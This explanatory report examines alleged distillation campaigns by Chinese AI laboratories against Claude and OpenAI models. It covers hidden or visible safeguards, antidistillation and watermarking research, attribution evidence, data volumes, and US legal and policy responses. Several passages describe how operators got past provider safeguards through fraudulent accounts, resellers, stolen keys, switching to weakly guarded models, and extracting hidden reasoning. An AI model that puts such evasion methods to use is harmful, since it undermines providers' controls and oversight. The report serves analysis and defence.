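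WinBuzzer (2026) describes this as a safeguard against distillation, but according to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic's interventions against distillation were visible. The episode is still relevant to the agencies' proposal because customers objected to the secrecy. The policy writer Dean Ball said that silent degradation could damage many kinds of work, including some of his own. Other critics pointed out that users might mistake an intervention for an ordinary model failure.

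By June 11 Anthropic had apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. It warned that visible safeguards might be easier to get around and produce more false alarms while it improved its classifiers. Silicon Canals adds that disclosure doesn't settle whether a provider alone should decide who counts as a legitimate AI researcher.

Even a disclosed switch can be hard to spot. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the change of model in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had completed each task. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback, and evaluators would not mistake a refusal for Fable's best attempt.

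The agencies' exception for evaluators would help only those the provider knows about, so it would not cover a student or a small company testing models before choosing one. Evaluators who have to identify themselves may also get different service from ordinary customers.

### Outputs that train students poorly

Researchers have been looking for ways to make reasoning traces less useful for training while keeping them useful to readers. A model gives every possible next word a score before choosing one. In antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, the provider uses a stand-in for the student model to estimate how much each word would harm the student's training, then adjusts the scores:

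new score = original score + λ × expected harm to the student

The provider chooses λ, the strength of the adjustment. At zero, the teacher model behaves normally. As λ rises, the trace becomes worse training material, but the teacher also produces more words that it would otherwise be unlikely to produce.

Readers can often see the damage in the traces. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the method mixed languages or produced meaningless fragments, sometimes even when the final answer was correct. A provider that checked only answer accuracy would miss this, but an operator who read a few traces would probably notice it.

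Later methods try to make changes to the reasoning trace harder to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* changes the steps that matter most to the rest of the reasoning. In its tests, the changed traces remained coherent, but student models trained on them did worse than those trained on the originals. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) changes the trace only after the teacher model has finished, so the edit can't affect the accuracy of the answer. It complicates the presentation to make the underlying method harder for the student to learn, which could also make the trace harder for a person to follow.

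*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses another model to rewrite the trace while keeping its meaning. Among models trained on the rewritten traces, performance fell more in the stronger ones, perhaps because they learned the corrupted patterns more thoroughly. That would be useful against large laboratories, which train strong models. The researchers also used rewriting to plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that a provider can later look for in a model trained on the text. Detecting it took few test questions and raised almost no false alarms. A watermark wouldn't stop the training, but the provider wouldn't be deliberately giving worse answers to a customer it had wrongly suspected.

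*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of a model's output only when a detector flags a query as malicious. It builds on a 2025 finding by Lippmann and Yang that much of a student model's improvement in reasoning comes from copying the teacher model's style. Ordinary customers would see a change only if the detector wrongly flagged their queries, so the number affected would depend on its error rate.

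These results conflict with DistillGuard's finding that most defences barely worked. The studies tested different methods, and a change designed to harm one student model may not harm another. Several studies also used school-level maths problems, whereas the reported campaigns often targeted coding and agentic work. Zhipu had Claude clean up the reasoning it collected, and similar cleaning might remove a defence that relies on style.

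Much of this research also assumes that the provider shows users the full trace, so it is less useful to Anthropic and OpenAI, which already withhold theirs, than to a provider that wants to keep its model's reasoning visible. If companies that hide the trace also degraded the visible answers, they would leave customers worse off for an uncertain benefit.

### Notice and appeals

When a provider bans, slows or downgrades an account, it should normally tell the customer, name the rule it thinks they broke, and explain how to appeal. Customers can't contest a restriction they don't know about. The provider doesn't have to reveal the signals behind its decision. For example, if it tells a software agency that the agency appears to be reselling access, the agency could respond with its client contracts without knowing whether a payment card or the timing of its requests led to the restriction.

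The provider has good reason to delay the notice while watching a confirmed campaign. It could limit the delay to, say, two weeks, after which staff must ban the account, clear it or get a colleague's approval to continue. If the provider altered answers during that time and then cleared the customer, it should tell the customer which answers it altered and refund their cost. Otherwise the customer might keep relying on work the provider deliberately made worse.

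When a provider bans a cluster of accounts, reviewers should consider each appeal individually. A reviewer who knows that 4,900 of 5,000 accounts belonged to one campaign may reject appeals from the other hundred without much thought. Reviewers should ask what connects each account to the operator and whether the connection has an innocent explanation. A shared university address, for example, would be a poor reason to uphold a ban if the customer's own requests looked normal.

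The operators of a fraudulent campaign can also appeal. If a provider let every account make 100 exchanges a day during a ten-day review, an operator with 5,000 accounts could collect another 5 million exchanges. The provider could instead offer temporary access only to customers who verify their identity, and allow each person one open appeal at a time. A business could then keep a basic service running, though anyone without an accepted identity document would need another way to prove who they were.

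Anthropic could publish the success rate of appeals against distillation bans separately from its overall appeal figures, along with the typical wait for a decision. Customers could then judge how often Anthropic gets these cases wrong and how long it takes to correct them. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives in its Fable safeguards. Successful appeals could help reduce them if staff recorded which signal led to each wrongful ban and checked other accounts banned for the same reason, including those whose owners never appealed.

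## Judging who was behind a campaign and what it gained

A provider can ban an account for breaking its rules without knowing who was behind it. Naming a company or showing that its models improved takes more evidence. Press reports often fail to distinguish these claims. Asianet Newsable's headline, *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*, goes further than OpenAI did, because OpenAI linked only part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

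A full accusation makes five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Best published support |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts were fraudulent | Records showing a false identity, location, payment method or purpose | Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of the accounts they banned |
| One operator ran them | Links that a reseller's unrelated customers would not share | Anthropic on DeepSeek's synchronised traffic |
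| A named company directed the work | Ties to its staff and to systems that only it controls | Anthropic on customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded |
| The outputs trained a particular model | Training records, or traces in the model itself | Anthropic on Alibaba's training examples for Qwen |
| The model improved as a result | A comparison of the model trained with and without the outputs | None for any named model |

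Some of these claims can be true when others are false. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, so it could have trained its models on Claude's outputs even if it never ran a fraudulent account. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The paper is good evidence that some Qwen models were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but not that anyone opened a false account to get them.

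### Anthropic's "high confidence"

In a February announcement, Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence". It relied on network addresses, request metadata and the operators' infrastructure, and in some cases on information from other companies that had seen the same operators on their platforms. Anthropic didn't define "high confidence" in the announcement or say how often such attributions are wrong.

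Anthropic used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers at the company. In the Moonshot campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and infrastructure, and also compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product roadmap.

The links to staff are the strongest of these, because a reseller's payment card or server can't identify its customers. Still, an engineer in China might use Claude through a reseller for private work, and the metadata could identify that engineer without implicating the employer. Private use is unlikely to explain 3.4 million exchanges, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of them it traced to Moonshot's staff and how many it added because they looked similar.

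The timing of a company's model release is, by itself, weak evidence that the company was behind a campaign. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and investigators count any campaign that ends in the three weeks before a release as a match. Those windows cover about 126 days of the year, so a campaign unrelated to the company would match about 35% of the time.

Anthropic again claimed high confidence in September, and some of its new evidence points more directly to the companies. Whoever forwarded Kimi customers' requests to Claude needed access to those customers' traffic, which makes a rogue employee or an unrelated reseller a poor explanation. But Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi models, so other companies can host them too. An investigator would need to confirm that the requests came from Moonshot's own service. Anthropic says they did but does not publish the records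 that would show it.

Anthropic also says Zhipu's employees switched to other models "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Investigators must have seen something the employees wrote to know their reasons. Such direct statements are better evidence of purpose than traffic patterns, but readers have only Anthropic's description of them. The evidence on MiniMax's alleged resale service is weaker because Anthropic does not explain how it connected the shell company to MiniMax.

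### OpenAI's narrower finding

The Tribune reports that OpenAI tied only part of the July campaign, a "core cluster", to individuals associated with Moonshot. That wording does not mean that the company gave the orders, and "associated with" could describe a senior manager, a contractor or a former employee.

Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI also left out how many users were linked to Moonshot, how often the attempts succeeded and which models they targeted. Johnson notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the Moonshot link. OpenAI's claim is therefore no better documented than Anthropic's, but it is easier to defend because OpenAI asserted less. Anyone who wants to repeat the claim accurately has to keep its limits.

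The two companies' findings support each other less than they would if each had worked alone. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging information about copying attempts in April 2026, according to *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article in the Russian-language outlet The Insider. If one provider tells another that an address belongs to Moonshot, and both later name Moonshot because of that address, both are relying on the same piece of evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if they had separately traced different accounts to the same staff.

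Providers could let outsiders check their attributions without making customers' data public. An independent reviewer could examine the records under a confidentiality agreement, attribute a sample of accounts without seeing the provider's conclusions, and publish how often their conclusions matched. The sample should include some accounts from resellers with no known link to any laboratory, to test whether such accounts are wrongly attributed to one.

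### How a shared reseller misleads investigators

Many of the signals that link accounts come from the reseller, which chooses the payment cards, the servers and often how requests are spread across accounts. A reseller could account for both the payment methods and the timing that DeepSeek's accounts shared in February, so the metadata that led to DeepSeek's researchers is better evidence of who the customer was.

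Even a correct identification can lead to a wrong total. In this invented example, a reseller's pool carries a million exchanges in a week.

| Source of the traffic | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 200,000 |
| Laboratory B | 100,000 |
| Students, programmers and other customers | 700,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 |

An investigator who finds Laboratory A's staff in the pool and attributes every account to that laboratory will overstate its use fivefold. Another provider that finds Laboratory B first could attribute the same kind of pool to Laboratory B. To avoid these errors, investigators need to separate the exchanges within each account, for example by a fixed instruction that only one laboratory adds to its requests. Alibaba's campaign had such an instruction, which probably helped Anthropic distinguish Alibaba's requests from the DeepSeek and Xiaomi requests on some of the same accounts.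 Anthropic doesn't say whether it separated them that way.

Forwarded customer requests can also mislead investigators, because their content describes the customer. If a bank's engineer asks Kimi for help and Moonshot forwards the request, an investigator could find the bank's name, internal code and passwords in it and conclude that the bank had evaded Anthropic's controls, even though the bank knew nothing about the forwarding.

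### The joint advisory's dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. V3 first came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

| Models on the agencies' list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
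| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Names too imprecise to date | Unclear | Unclear |

*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) also dates GPT-5 to August 2025. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until December 2025. Even if the agencies meant those later versions, collection must have continued well past mid-2025 to include the newest teacher models, so either the period or the list is wrong.

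MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2. But M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so MiniMax could have used Gemini 3 Pro for a later version of M2 but not for the original.

These errors undermine any claim that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped produce the R1 that made DeepSeek famous. They also weaken the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, so the missing cost could only be for outputs from models available before the end of 2024.

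Despite these errors, DeepSeek could still have trained the original R1 on outputs from GPT-4o or another early model, as OpenAI had alleged before the agencies made their claims. Anthropic's evidence about DeepSeek's activity in 2026 is a separate matter. But the errors are a reason to ask for the underlying evidence before accepting the agencies' broader conclusion that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

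The agencies add that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which does not mean it ordered them. The Straits Times reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation in manufacturing but does not instruct companies to distil American models.

### Moonshot's and Beijing's replies

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically on X the next day that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

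The true window was probably longer. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 by June 11, about five weeks before K3, although US export controls then kept people from using it until the end of the month. Nobody could train a model of K3's size from scratch in five weeks, but a company could fine-tune a nearly finished model on some new data. Xian's reply weakens the claim that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

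Two other sources give reason to doubt that Fable contributed much to K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concludes from the timeline that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. Anthropic, which had the logs, described the campaigns it attributed in September as targeting its Opus-class models, and didn't repeat the government's claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data for K3. The agencies that made this claim don't give a number.

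OpenAI's evidence doesn't help with K3 either, because the spike in requests came on July 24 and 25, more than a week after K3 launched. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware.

*US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, by Feng, reports that Moonshot told Chinese media K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. This explanation leaves open whether Moonshot used fraudulent accounts. Moonshot first denied distilling K3 two months before Anthropic accused it of forwarding customers' requests.

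Shen also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed to the lack of published evidence. Some argued that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted, so copying them isn't theft of intellectual property. That argument is about whether to call the copying theft, and it would apply equally to a company that used its own name and paid full price.

According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, China's commerce ministry said the American agencies' accusations had no "factual or legal" basis and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies. This complete denial is hard to reconcile with the Chinese internet regulator's reported investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot, though officials may have been checking a claim they did not yet believe.

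### Traces of Claude in Kimi K3

Some evidence about a model's training comes from its own answers. Soon after K3's launch, people shared a screenshot of the model calling itself Claude. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then sampled K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a substantial share of them. His sample is more useful than a screenshot, which anyone could fake or pick from hundreds of ordinary answers.

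Lambert explains how distillation produces this effect. A model trained to predict the next word learns groups of words that often appear together in its training data, which can include a statement that the speaker is Claude. But public web pages also contain conversations with Claude, and a developer can buy transcripts from vendors. Greenblatt's finding supports the claim that K3 learned from text Claude wrote, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got the text or how much it used.

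*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested whether K3 had also picked up Claude's character. Prompting K3 to be Claude did not change its style or behaviour. By default, K3 matched Claude's safety profile on the test questions, but other Western frontier models did too, so a similar safety profile is poor evidence of copying. The researchers suggest that any Claude material in K3's training had merged into its single default character.

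If a provider had watermarked its outputs before the campaign, finding that watermark in a suspect model's outputs would be stronger evidence, because the pattern would be unlikely to occur by chance. The model could still have been trained on text from a reseller's logs, so the watermark would identify the source of the text but not who collected it.

### How much training data the exchanges contain

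Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made the most widely used estimate of how many tokens the February campaigns involved. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion, nearly all from MiniMax and Moonshot. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for his institute's Olmo 3 model came to 20 billion tokens, and he thought a tenfold increase would be reasonable. He concluded that the campaigns could meaningfully improve a model's later training but were not a crucial factor.

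The assumed length matters a great deal. The table applies Lambert's range, and a much lower figure of 1,000 tokens for comparison, to three reported totals.

| Reported exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February: 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| All three companies, February: 16 million | 16 billion | 160 billion | 400 billion |
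| Alibaba, September: 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

Repeated text can inflate these figures. A coding agent usually sends the whole conversation again with each request. If it makes 50 requests and each adds 500 tokens, the model processes 637,500 tokens in total, or 12,750 per exchange, which is within Lambert's range. The finished conversation is only 25,000 tokens long, about one twenty-fifth of that total. An estimate that counts text sent to the model as well as its answers could therefore greatly overstate the amount of useful training data.

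The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argues in *China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026) that the February totals are large even when divided among the three companies. It says each company's share would be "orders of magnitude" larger than DeepSeek R1's fine-tuning data, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. However, an equal third of Lambert's estimate would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that data, which is at most a little over one order of magnitude. The actual shares were also far from equal, and DeepSeek's was between a quarter and three-fifths the size of R1's fine-tuning data.

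Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model and thought a small team had probably collected them for an experiment. That judgement looks a little too dismissive given the comparison with R1, because well-chosen data on grading or reasoning could help even in that amount. He was also writing before Anthropic counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July. At the same length per exchange, those would contain 121 to 303 billion tokens, though DeepSeek forwarded an unknown share of the requests to serve its customers.

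Collecting more exchanges doesn't produce a proportional gain. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts with high-quality answers. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were about 150 times that, so the company probably discarded many, used several exchanges to make each example, or used Claude for other work.

### How much the data could improve a model

Distilled examples are most useful when a model is starting to learn a new skill. Lambert gives the example of a difficult physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A rival could collect a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune its own model on them so that it starts solving some of the problems. After that, the rival has to generate and filter more data and improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

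That last stage, reinforcement learning, limits what a rival can copy. Lambert notes in Interconnects that producing the attempts takes most of the computing, and another company's model can't supply them. An outside model can still grade the attempts, as DeepSeek had Claude do. Lambert thinks such grading is too messy to give a large gain and that using Fable for it would be too expensive. The expense argument is weaker if a laboratory pays a reseller a tenth of the official price or uses stolen keys.

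The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert says researchers have often found that adding outputs from a particular teacher model unexpectedly makes the student model worse, and that a smaller teacher sometimes works better. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that frontier outputs are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but believes Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without them.

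The Center for a New American Security draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' behaviour. It argues that running such elaborate campaigns in a fiercely competitive market would be a "remarkable strategic error" if the data didn't help. This shows that the companies expected a benefit, but not a large one, because access through resellers was cheap. The Center also cites Chinese researchers who have described a reliance on shortcuts, and suggests that China's weak industry for expert-written training data has left developers dependent on American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* replies that such an industry is easy to enter and would grow to meet demand. It predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories without a large parent company's data.

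Performance gaps can't settle the disagreement. Clark reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found two recent open Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Distillation could have narrowed the gap, but so could better engineering or more computing power. Kratsios himself gave another possible explanation for K3 when he alleged, according to The Insider, that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more of them in Thailand.

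K3's best results don't disprove distillation either, because a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. K3 beat Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, whose chief executive told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But Lambert believes a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

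A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data. The Center for a New American Security explains that outside analysts have neither the original model nor the training data, and that a full-scale comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller tests are possible, and Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the reported campaigns collected. It has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain was two points on a test or twenty. Naming the starting model and publishing the number of examples and the scores before and after training would show the size of the gain without helping anyone evade controls.

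Recent enforcement could provide a rough test, if Anthropic really has cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. Feng reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research institute, told Voice of America that action against distillation would affect intermediate releases first. But on November 19 a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule by late November, and if it falls further behind, analysts will struggle to separate the effect of the enforcement from that of the rule.

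### Who benefits from the accusations

Anthropic and OpenAI both have commercial reasons to blame distillation for their rivals' progress. Both are preparing to go public, and Asianet Newsable cites private-market valuations of $1.27 trillion for Anthropic and $922 billion for OpenAI. Investors can hope that better controls will restore the American lead if Chinese developers caught up by copying, but that lead is worth less if they caught up through their own research while charging less. Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for chip export controls.

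The same companies also have reasons to keep quiet, because disclosing a campaign means admitting that thousands of false accounts got through and that a safeguard failed. A provider is therefore more likely to exaggerate what a campaign achieved than to invent one. Readers can give more weight to statements that go against a provider's interests, such as OpenAI's warning that the attempts it counted were "not necessarily successful".

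Others in the debate have interests too. Moonshot wants credit for K3, and the Chinese government wants to protect its companies from American restrictions. Lambert's institute builds open models and used other models' outputs for Olmo 3, so a broad campaign against distillation would hurt it. His token estimate is still useful because readers can see his assumption and change it.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic has also faced a case over scraping Reddit.

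American AI companies defend their data collection as fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They can also point out that the distillation campaigns involved stolen cards and false identities, while reading a public web page involves neither. That distinction is reasonable for ordinary web pages but weaker for the books, because the authors' complaint was partly about how Anthropic had obtained its copies.

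The criticism is stronger when applied to the ban on training rival models. According to Interconnects, academics and small American developers worried for years about breaking such terms, but by February 2026 no provider had taken action against any of the smaller developers. If a provider ignores violations by some developers but calls the same conduct theft when others do it, people may suspect that it cares more about competition than about the rule. The provider can respond by basing its case on the false accounts, which would break its terms no matter who opened them.

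## Law, government action and sharing between companies

US law gives a provider little protection against someone who trains a rival model on its outputs, but rather more against someone who lied to get them. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) therefore argues that policy should target fraudulent access rather than turn outputs into a new kind of property. Variant reads the law in much the same way in *License to Distill*, but it is an investment firm that wants challengers to be able to distil.

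As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have sued a laboratory over distillation, but providers have sued over other misuse. Microsoft sued the group that sold access through stolen keys, and in June 2026 Google sued a Chinese network that had allegedly used Gemini to target hundreds of thousands of Americans with financial fraud, according to The Decoder.

### What a provider could sue for

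| Claim | What the provider must prove | What false accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | An agreement with the defendant, a breach and a resulting loss | A breach of the rules on accurate details and resale |
| Unauthorised computer access | Access without permission and, in a civil case, at least $5,000 of loss | Evidence that the operator came back after a ban |
| Fraud | A knowing lie that the provider relied on, and a resulting loss | The lie |
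| Trade secrets | A genuine secret, reasonable protection and improper means of getting it | Misrepresentation, which counts as improper means |
| Copyright in outputs | Ownership of a protected work, and copying | Very little |

Under contract law, the ban on training competing models is harder to enforce than the rules on access. A distiller could argue that the ban restricts competition, or that federal copyright law overrides it. The second argument, called preemption, is that a contract claim about copying is in substance a copyright claim. It can succeed even when the copied text has no copyright, which would leave the provider with neither a contract claim nor a copyright claim over the copying. Anthropic's terms weaken its position further because they give customers ownership of the outputs.

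Rules against giving false details and reselling access concern conduct, so they should survive preemption. The provider must still show a loss that came from the access. When X, the social network, sued the data-collection company Bright Data, the court accepted that X's terms were binding but dismissed the contract claim because the only loss X had described came from the copying and sale of data. An AI provider would do better to claim stolen credits, unpaid bills and the cost of its investigation. It would have less to claim from an operator who paid full price.

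When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping, Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims. Variant reports that the federal court disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. The ruling is useful to a provider enforcing its own terms, but Anthropic would have to contradict its earlier position to rely on it.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, so Anthropic could sue the account holders but would struggle to hold SenseTime liable without showing that SenseTime and the account holders had acted together. Proof is another problem, according to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*. When an operator spreads requests across proxies and many accounts, the provider has to establish who acted, through which account, with what intent, and what measurable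 harm followed.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, covers access to data but not what happens to the data afterwards. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break it merely by using permitted access for an improper purpose. A customer who trains a rival model from an honest account therefore probably doesn't violate the Act, but someone who gets past a barrier risks liability. Sokhansanj cites United States v. Cuomo, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Someone who uses a stolen API key is in a similar position.

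Courts in scraping cases have also accepted that returning through fake accounts after losing permission can break the law. Alibaba's alleged move to a second pool of accounts fits that theory. Whether a provider can meet the $5,000 threshold is less predictable, because some courts count only harm to the computer systems while others include the cost of investigating the intrusion. In the second group, 50 hours of staff time at $100 an hour would be enough. A provider that may want to sue should log those hours and keep dated records of its bans. It should also write directly to the company it suspects, because the company could argue that it never received a notice sent to a false name.

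Fraud law applies most naturally to a false name or a fake start-up, but the provider must have relied on the lie. If the provider never asked who owned the applicant, it can't easily claim that it was misled about ownership. A sign-up form that asks about ownership and place of use creates a record of the applicant's specific answers.

Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, the crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. The case is much simpler when the operator paid with stolen cards. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court held that the defendant need not have intended to cause the victim a financial loss, which could matter when an operator lied about its identity but paid its bills. A court would still have to decide whether a model's answers count as property.

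A trade-secret claim is difficult because the developer must identify the secret, yet any account holder can obtain ordinary answers and the distiller never sees the model's weights. The most helpful precedent is Compulife Software v. Newman, where an appeals court allowed a claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes. Each quote was publicly available, but together they revealed much of a private database. No court has extended this reasoning to a model's outputs.

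Newer evidence has strengthened the trade-secret claim. In July, Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done so. A provider could now point to reasoning traces that it encrypted and an operator extracted by deception, though a court would still have to find that the traces were valuable because they were secret. Guan notes in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that trade-secret law permits reverse engineering. That protection covers people who acquired a product fairly, so an operator using false accounts probably loses it.

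Copyright is the weakest of these claims. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* reports that the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human authorship to protect an output. If a provider established a copyright, the distiller could plead fair use, and the provider would have to argue against the defence that AI companies use when authors sue them.

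### Defendants abroad

Variant calls the claims against Chinese laboratories "a right without a remedy", because a provider could win a judgment but would rarely collect on it. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, also thinks US courts would find it very hard to deal with conduct in China.

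Even serving a complaint can take a long time. Disney and other studios sued MiniMax for copyright infringement, and in late December 2025 they told the judge they were still trying to serve the company, according to Sustainable Tech Partner.

A suit can still be useful if the operator depends on something a court can reach. Storm-2139, for example, depended on a website that Microsoft seized. A provider could also pursue a reseller's American bank account, or a member of the group who lives in a country that cooperates. Such suits disrupt the suppliers more than the laboratory they supply, so they are probably worth the expense only when the provider has found a supplier that several campaigns use.

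### Washington's response

The White House memo of April 23, 2026 contained four commitments, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The administration would tell AI companies which foreign actors were distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold the actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent Beijing a formal message.

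Congress's main proposal is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced on April 15, it would require the Secretary of State to determine within 180 days which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, the bill would also create a public list of attackers and have officials vote on whether to restrict exports to them. The president could also block their property but wouldn't have to, which leaves room to bargain with a company that stops.

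The bill defines an attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve at least one of evading access controls, using false credentials, or breaking a term that forbids training other models on the outputs. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) considers the bill a good way to legislate on these attacks but objects that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service.

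The objection is sound. The bill covers any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so a French university that opened an account in its own name and trained a small model on the answers could qualify. The bill would not apply to American companies, including xAI, which Elon Musk testified in 2026 had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Congress could narrow the definition to deception by removing the condition about training terms and the reference to "contractual" access controls.

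The definition of an account supplier, by contrast, is too narrow. It covers foreign entities that knowingly help others get around location restrictions, with an exception for tools that support free expression. It would not cover a seller in the United States. It might also miss a seller who helped a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore get around Anthropic's ownership rule, since that rule doesn't depend on where the firm is.

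The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Neither chamber appears to have passed it since. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists only export provisions about chips from the November negotiations. If the bill doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

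### Threats of sanctions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on July 23 that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List can receive controlled American goods and technology only under licence. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six companies but imposed no penalty.

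*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had taken no such action by October. In November, Commerce added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to the list, but Megaspeed's case concerns restricted chips. No laboratory appears to have been listed or sanctioned for distillation by early December.

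Zhipu's history suggests that a listing alone would achieve little. The US Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Anthropic still attributed millions of exchanges to Zhipu in the summer of 2026. Listed companies have also created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, much as resellers open new accounts after a ban.

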